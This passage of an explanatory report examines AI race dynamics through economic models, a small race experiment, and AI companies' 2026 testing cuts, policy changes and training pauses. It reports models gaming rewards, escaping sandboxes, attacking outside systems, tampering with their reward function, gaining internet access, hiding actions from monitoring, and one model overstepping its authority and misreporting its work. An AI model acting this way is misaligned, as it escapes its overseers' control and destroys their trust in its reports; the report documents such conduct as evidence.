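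Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave them all better off. In Gan's model, when one lab slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is large compared with their existing business, but speed up if it is small. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between these two responses, so rivals don't respond to a small change.

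Spending more on safety also reduces risk less when labs are racing. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under the common rule, the same safety share would lower it to 4.1%. Gan applies this result to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can make each lab safer without slowing the race.

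In the model, open source has a surprisingly large effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each would face the full effect of its own research on the shared danger, so all would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even if nobody required it. In practice, labs publish after a delay that gives them a head start, and they would still want to keep their best ideas private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The result is therefore more useful for understanding what makes secrecy profitable than for choosing a policy.

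### When restraint can hold

Two rivals may slow down without a binding rule if each can see what the other does and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one, whatever the firms do. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

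A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. Both therefore earn more if they advance together. Pacing means that they advance at speed g, exactly along the threshold. It pays better than racing only if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth what it is actually worth, given that the real rate may rise as the firms get further ahead of safety. If the rate above the threshold really is constant, the condition takes two lines to derive. Let h be that rate and r the discount rate. Then, as multiples of current profit,

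value of pacing = 1/(r − g(a − b)),
value of racing = 1/(r + h − (a − b)).

Racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b) but adds the hazard h, so pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

With time in years and assumed values of g = 0.5, a = 0.10 and b = 0.06, pacing is worthwhile for a firm only if the effective hazard is at least g(a − b) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or about 2% a year. Below that, a firm would leave any pacing arrangement because racing earns more even if its rival also races.

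A higher cutoff, (1 − g)a, is 5% a year in this example. Above it, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that always races. Between 2% and 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can get there by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, gets a payoff of 0.3396. Racing from the start would give it 0.3448, which is only 1.5% more but enough to make it race.

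The firms can therefore restrain themselves only when the yearly danger is high, but even a low yearly danger adds up. At 1.5% a year, both firms in the example would race, and the chance of disaster within 30 years would be 36%. They accept this risk because they discount the future and would lose only their own profits in a disaster. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would start pacing at a lower level of danger.

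The firms' beliefs about the hazard therefore matter as much as the hazard itself. Two firms that wrongly thought the hazard was 1% would race when they should go slower. The model leaves out this mistake because it assumes both firms know the hazard exactly.

#### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

A company usually has a more capable model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new capability. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore gains a lead before its rival can react. When both outcomes are possible and the hazard stays below the higher cutoff, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough.

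How short the lag must be depends heavily on the danger. In the example above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 8% a year, their formula allows a lag of about seven months if the hazard is 2.1% and more than six years if it is 3%. Hidden progress is therefore most damaging when pacing is only slightly more attractive than racing. Outside evaluators who can see internal models would shorten the lag, which is an argument for Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators.

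Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can respond only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that breaks away, but only if they see it happen. Transparency should therefore help while companies release one model after another and can react to each other. Near a step that would give one company a permanent advantage, companies would have no time to punish each other, and knowing that a rival is close behind might do more harm.

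The models also differ on how better safety research affects the race. In Gan's model, labs respond to it by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but it falls only to 66% because the labs speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint because it raises the speed at which firms can advance safely, so they gain less by racing. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh give a cautious firm a safe path along which its profits keep growing, while Gan's labs face some danger at every speed. If developers could tell how fast they can safely go, safety research might discourage racing as well as make it less dangerous.

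### What people do in a small race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 participants online and had them play in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round, for an average of nine rounds.

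Choosing Unsafe also earned more in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

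Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected a higher maximum risk to make players more careful, but the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% chose Unsafe about equally often. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, but it didn't.

The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. By choosing Unsafe just once, the same player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, this carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff rises to about 99. Choosing Unsafe every round in that group would bring only about 12. It isn't obvious that AI development also rewards a little recklessness so much more than a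 lot.

The researchers chose the analyses behind the title's findings after seeing these results. The analyses covered 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that players followed their opponents. In the fullest analysis, when the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

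The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply the opposite effect, with each step of lead raising the odds by about 19%. Some players who were ahead seem to have kept choosing Unsafe. "People copy their rivals" is therefore a better summary than "falling behind drives unsafe development", which is too strong.

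That pattern modestly supports the idea that one company's restraint could encourage restraint in others, and that recklessness could spread in the same way. But each player's choices depend on everything both players have done earlier in the game, so the researchers don't claim that one round's choice caused the next.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group who developed the technology alone. A player who chose Unsafe also risked only their own winnings, whereas in the theoretical models one firm's disaster ruins the others too. Players might have been more careful if their choices could have hurt others, or less careful because they would have borne only part of the loss.

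It's also hard to generalize from people playing a short online game for small sums to companies with boards, regulators, investors and safety staff. About 44% of the participants were from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and there is no reason to think they had run a technology company. The tendency to respond to a rival's latest move may carry over. Fernández Domingos and Han note that it also appears in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

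### Whether safety has to slow a developer down

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that safety slows a developer down, and so do the rules of the experiment. People who expect companies to compete on safety would dispute that assumption.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the chance of disaster depends heavily on how much precautions also improve the system. Suppose they improve it enough that a team's score falls by only half its level of safety. A team then gains half as much by skimping on safety, which has the same effect as doubling μ. With five teams, maximum enmity, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If precautions improved the system enough to leave the score unchanged, no team would gain by skimping and the danger would disappear, regardless of the number of teams or their enmity.

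But customers reward only the precautions they notice, so the safety tax could be close to zero for ordinary reliability but still high for the precautions that prevent a catastrophe.

In the other two models, racing would be dangerous even with a safety tax of zero, because capabilities can grow faster than safety knowledge. Gan's labs always give safety the same share of their computing power, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't affect how fast the safety threshold rises. If faster AI development sped up safety research just as much, Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms would never get ahead of the threshold.

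## What AI companies did to testing and safeguards under pressure

The behavior of AI companies is more direct evidence than models and small experiments, but the quality of that evidence varies. Some of it comes from the companies' own documents, and some from unnamed staff who spoke to reporters. The claim that competition motivated the companies is usually an inference.

### From six months to a few days

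In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests, while testers of a newer model, o3, got days. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The word "reckless" in the headline of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* comes from a current tester, who thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

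A 2024 report had already described a rushed launch of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. According to Windows Central, an unnamed source said the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests. In the same article, a person who knew about GPT-4's tests said they uncovered dangerous capabilities two months in, so a one-week test using the same methods would have ended about seven weeks too early. The argument against shorter tests is weak on whether the extra weeks would find anything, and this account suggests they can, though it is one unnamed person's recollection.

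In its reply, as reported by The Decoder, OpenAI defended the shorter tests more than it denied them. The company pointed to automated testing, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained more fully that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated evaluations that could keep up. It added that experts would still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated evaluations measured the right things.

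Automation could explain much of the reduction in testing. Testers who had to write their questions from scratch for GPT-4 could reuse them on later models, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. But it doesn't explain why some tests were missing. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can give it extra training for that task, which takes custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing unfinished versions, though OpenAI says these were nearly identical to the final ones.

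Automation probably explains why OpenAI could shorten its testing, but it doesn't give a company a reason to skip the slow tests. Competition is a plausible reason why OpenAI didn't use the time it saved to run more tests.

Testing can also fall behind without anyone cutting it. In explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says it supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

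Longer tests might not have caught the failures of 2026 anyway. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. In September, Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that companies often run models internally with key safeguards switched off, so the evaluations they publish may not represent how they have used the models. Chan linked this problem only tentatively to the recent incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

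Google and xAI were each late to publish a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. These dates don't show whether the tests themselves were late, short or missing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

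OpenAI's 2025 framework also says the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for a rival's behaviour to affect its own standards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered them.

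Anthropic went further by dropping a commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy, first published in September 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of capability. The company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives rivalry as the reason for weakening a safety promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy also says that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Companies rarely name competition so plainly as the reason for such a change.

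Anthropic gave other reasons. It had found that models could approach a danger threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. Some of the strongest protections also looked impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

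Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, though the timing doesn't show that it copied Anthropic.

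Williams and Freund add that version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also think that requiring a company to pause when it crosses a threshold, as the old policy did, gives it a reason not to admit crossing it. Their first reaction to the change was rather negative, but they came to prefer an honest, weaker policy to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

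Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. But Anthropic does not promise to delay when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. Three more versions had taken effect by 26 May.

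Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals didn't match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. This could matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both stable. If every company waits for the others to improve first, none of them will. On the other hand, by making a conditional promise, Anthropic tells rivals that it will show restraint too if they can prove theirs.

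Companies seem to copy each other's policies. Williams and Freund count 11 that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, which supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But Williams and Freund worry that the same companies will now use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own.

### How much goes to safety

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to align superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024. Unnamed staff told reporters that the team had never received that share, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. His account is stronger evidence because he gave it under his own name, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did with the computing power instead.

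OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Some of the monitoring systems inspect a model's internal activity with every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

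This figure for a safety tax is unusually concrete and not very high. If the overhead applied to everything a company did, the company would need 1.2 times its present computing power to do the same work. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the company would make up the difference in about seven weeks. In practice the overhead applies only to the activity OpenAI monitors. Anthropic likewise says it introduced its 2025 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at a reasonable cost, though it doubts that this will hold for stronger safeguards.

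The figures on staff are less informative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that, in an effort that began in April, the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company also paused most new product features. The post gives no total for staff or spending, so the share that went to safety is unknown. According to Business Standard, Jon Benton, who left Anthropic around the end of August, complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". He was in a position to know, but his complaint included no figures.

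### What the companies held back in 2026

The strongest evidence that companies did not simply cut testing and safeguards under pressure is a series of pauses. The companies themselves documented most of these pauses, mainly in the Anthropic and OpenAI posts from August and in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The training environments in the table are the tasks on which models practise and earn rewards.

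| 2026 | What the company held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of a training run | Three days of training | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | About a month | Flawed environments were arriving faster than it could fix them |
| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
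| Summer | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | It wanted better safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
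| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release date | The model overstepped its authority and misreported its work |

The large training pauses all followed incidents. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. But Anthropic's measures in February and April came months before the summer's incidents, and Amodei says the company also held back its Mythos model from February to June. So companies sometimes hold back without first being publicly embarrassed. The account of the February and April measures calls for some caution, though, because it was posted on 31 August, when Anthropic had good reason to show that it had been careful all along.

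#### Training tasks made in a hurry

The April freeze is also evidence that haste lets flaws into training. Anthropic says that by spring it was making training environments faster than its review system could check them. Some had flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and returned them to use only after fixing them.

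Anthropic then tested the effects of such flaws by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed computing environment meant to contain it) and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did nothing as bad in the same simulated attacks, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

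The experiment shows that faulty training can produce dangerous behaviour, but it used a higher concentration of faulty tasks than normal training, where they are mixed with many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to its own incidents. It doesn't say why it was making training environments so quickly, so any link to competition with rivals is an inference.

#### What the pauses cost

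OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed on hold in August. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are up to a few months apart, so the pauses were shorter than a typical lead. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, which reduced what OpenAI stood to lose. The pauses show that a company will pause for weeks when its own models have broken into somebody else's systems, but not whether it would do so for six months.

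Even so, OpenAI says its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 7 August it announced that it was slowing the development of Astra because the model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might have been the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had these capabilities and judged its safeguards good enough for a release.

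OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause should end. Before it resumed training on 1 October, it had AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to reach the live internet, which it then closed. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

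#### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company based the decision on internal tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, a day before its developer conference. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" and said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, though the original report didn't say which.

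The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed a clear improvement. OpenAI had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, it was shelving Astra's successor for being less trustworthy, so alignment gains in one model evidently don't always carry over to the next.

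Shelving the model was probably a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it might seem. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said more would follow soon. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company interested only in sales might have held it back too. The decision concerned release to customers, for whom Jain said the bar is especially high, and left open how OpenAI may use the model internally.

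### Competition or something else

In 2026, AI companies paused training and held back a model despite fierce competition, so competition alone doesn't determine how careful they are. They probably did so because the incidents had made carelessness more damaging to them. This supports the idea that companies respond to failures other people can see, but it is weak evidence of how they treat faults that haven't caused trouble yet.

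Investors can push companies to rush even without a race. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions and need ever better models to justify them. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. A developer with no rivals would still want to earn back its investment quickly, although it could wait longer without losing customers. Companies also have a motive to exaggerate the role of competition, since blaming rivals makes them look better than admitting they want the revenue.

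There is stronger evidence that competition led companies to weaken their promises than that it led them to shorten their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to their rivals in their policies, whereas the claim that OpenAI shortened its tests to keep up comes from unnamed staff.

### Why the White House Accord leaves speed free

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, and pacing across the industry, which means preventing a race to the bottom. It says preventing such a race takes coordination between companies and government that others can verify. The voluntary White House Accord helps mainly with pacing within a company, because it provides for audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

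Audits are much easier to agree on than a limit on the speed of AI development. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or held back a model that failed them, without comparing it with other companies. A speed limit would require the companies to agree on how to measure progress and who has to slow down most. It would also give an advantage to any developer that didn't sign, including those in China, and Trump has already refused such a limit.

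Mills notes that auditors would find it extremely difficult to review thousands of partly autonomous agents in real time, and that some evaluators' close ties to the industry raise doubts about their independence. Even a perfect audit of safety controls could miss the effects of a race. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a company with a careless rival close behind could continue at full speed and still pass an audit of whether it had kept its promises.

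## Whether alignment research can be sped up

A company that won't slow down could try to speed up its safety work, as OpenAI did when it automated its tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Alignment research is harder to speed up than testing because some of its steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Work that can't be shared out

Before researchers can build on a new idea, somebody has to understand it and find out where it fails. A manager can't give the second half of a research project like this to another team at the start, because nobody knows yet what it will involve. Other work has to wait for a model to test. Researchers can't find out whether they can supervise a model that works alone for a month until such a model exists, and adding more alignment researchers wouldn't make it exist any sooner.

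Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, uses a toy example to show why hours of work can't always replace calendar time. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year projects that many people can work on in parallel. The other 100 are four projects of 25 years each, which can run at the same time but can't go any faster. If AGI is 26 years away, there is time to finish everything with a year to spare. Suppose somebody's research then completes all 900 years of the parallel work but also brings AGI forward by two years. Each of the four long projects would still need another year when AGI arrives.

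Soares made up these numbers, and if the long projects took 25 years, a somewhat slower race wouldn't help a company that expects AGI within ten. His guess about which work is serial matters more. He thinks many people could study the behaviour of existing models in parallel, but a theory of how minds work might require a few people to spend years reworking the basic concepts, perhaps several times. If studying behaviour is enough, spending more money on researchers can make up for much of the time lost to a race.

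Parallel teams can still help with a serial problem when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose each of fifty teams independently has a 5% chance of finding a useful theory in three years. Any one team would probably fail, but there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, though the work still takes three years. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) used a simulated "dartboard experiment" to study how many attempts are worth making. When the main uncertainty is how valuable each attempt will be, and a few are worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts rises as the cost of each falls. So if AI makes experiments cheap, a lab should try more of them, even if the minimum time to an answer stays the same.

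Adding people can also slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of people who already know the project, and there is more coordination to do. Growing a team from five people to twenty raises the number of pairs who may need to coordinate from 10 to 190. Brooks himself called his rule an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies best to emergencies. When Anthropic moved product engineers to safety work in 2026, it probably gained less at first than one would expect from the number of engineers.

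AI agents avoid some of this trouble. A company can copy a trained agent in minutes, and the copy can read everything the others have found. Agents can also finish a single step faster than a person, so they can speed up work that must be done in sequence, which extra staff can't. But they can't shorten the wait for a long experiment to finish or for a person to decide whether the result means anything.

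### The tasks that stay slow

When AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, the slow ones end up taking most of the time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect:

total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of current working time spent on tasks AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster those tasks become. Suppose k is 20, and p is 80% for alignment research and 95% for capability research. Of every 100 days of alignment work, 80 shrink to 4 and the other 20 don't change, so the work takes 24 days, about 4.2 times as fast. The same amount of capability work takes 9.75 days, about 10.3 times as fast.

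| Speed-up of the automated tasks (assumed) | Alignment research, p = 0.8 | Capability research, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 20 times | 4.2 times | 10.3 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 16.8 times |
| No limit | 5 times | 20 times |

With these shares, the difference is small while AI helps only modestly, but it grows as AI improves. Even infinitely fast agents would make alignment research only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining 20% at human speed.

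The faster pace could also change which work finishes first. Suppose that, without AI, reaching a dangerous level of capability would take five years and the alignment research needed for it would take four, so alignment would finish a year early. With the 20-fold speed-up, the capability work takes just under six months and the alignment work about eleven and a half, so alignment finishes nearly six months late. The project has become more dangerous even though both kinds of work go faster. To restore the original order, developers would have to spread the capability work over about a year.

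The shares of 80% and 95% are only illustrative, and swapping them would reverse the result. Capability research also has slow parts, especially when researchers must wait for scarce computing power. OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

Better estimates would require companies to record how long their alignment and capability teams spend on each kind of task, and to compare how long similar tasks take with and without agents. OpenAI has published part of this. It sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. But the phases with the most agent output may not be the ones that take researchers the most time, and the company doesn't separate alignment from capability work. It also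 reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work, which makes a big difference to p.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, because existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Asking staff how much faster they think AI makes them is less useful. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own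 earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Ten faults that come with a score

There is good evidence that AI can already do one kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults were agreeing with users' mistakes, lying under pressure, making up claims, hiding uncertainty, leaking private information, showing social bias, seeking power, cheating on goals, giving in to jailbreaks (which disguise harmful requests) and obeying instructions hidden in the models' data.

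Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator and posted the result for the other four to read before trying again. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It was averaged over three to five public tests so that failing any one brought the whole score to zero. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

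For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each, and proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each person received $150.

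The agents had an advantage over the researchers. They tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, whereas the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored. Scores are noisy, so the top-scoring method of 150 will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

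Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a larger difference for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers closed 20%. But the agents' average uses the final results of runs that each included many attempts, while the researchers' average uses single proposals. A fairer test would give the researchers a week to revise their ideas.

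Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to align a stronger one, which is closer to what companies hope to do. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores are close, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit, which covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains in their study would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

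The agents relied heavily on ideas that people had already published. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods used variations on one known approach. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents given none. This may mean that agents don't need guidance on problems like these, but the experiment doesn't show that they could do without people's ideas, because both groups read the same survey of human research.

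People also had to choose the tests. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result didn't carry over to other benchmarks. The method worked because people had already recognised each fault and found several ways to measure it.

### Two questions that don't

A month earlier, in July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) assessed the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research without a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. They asked agents to answer the questions and write their own papers, which the original authors graded. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, which is fairly close to alignment. The other was about how a model that analyses tables can detect that new data differ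 from what it is used to.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of eleven project members surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents discarded the more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

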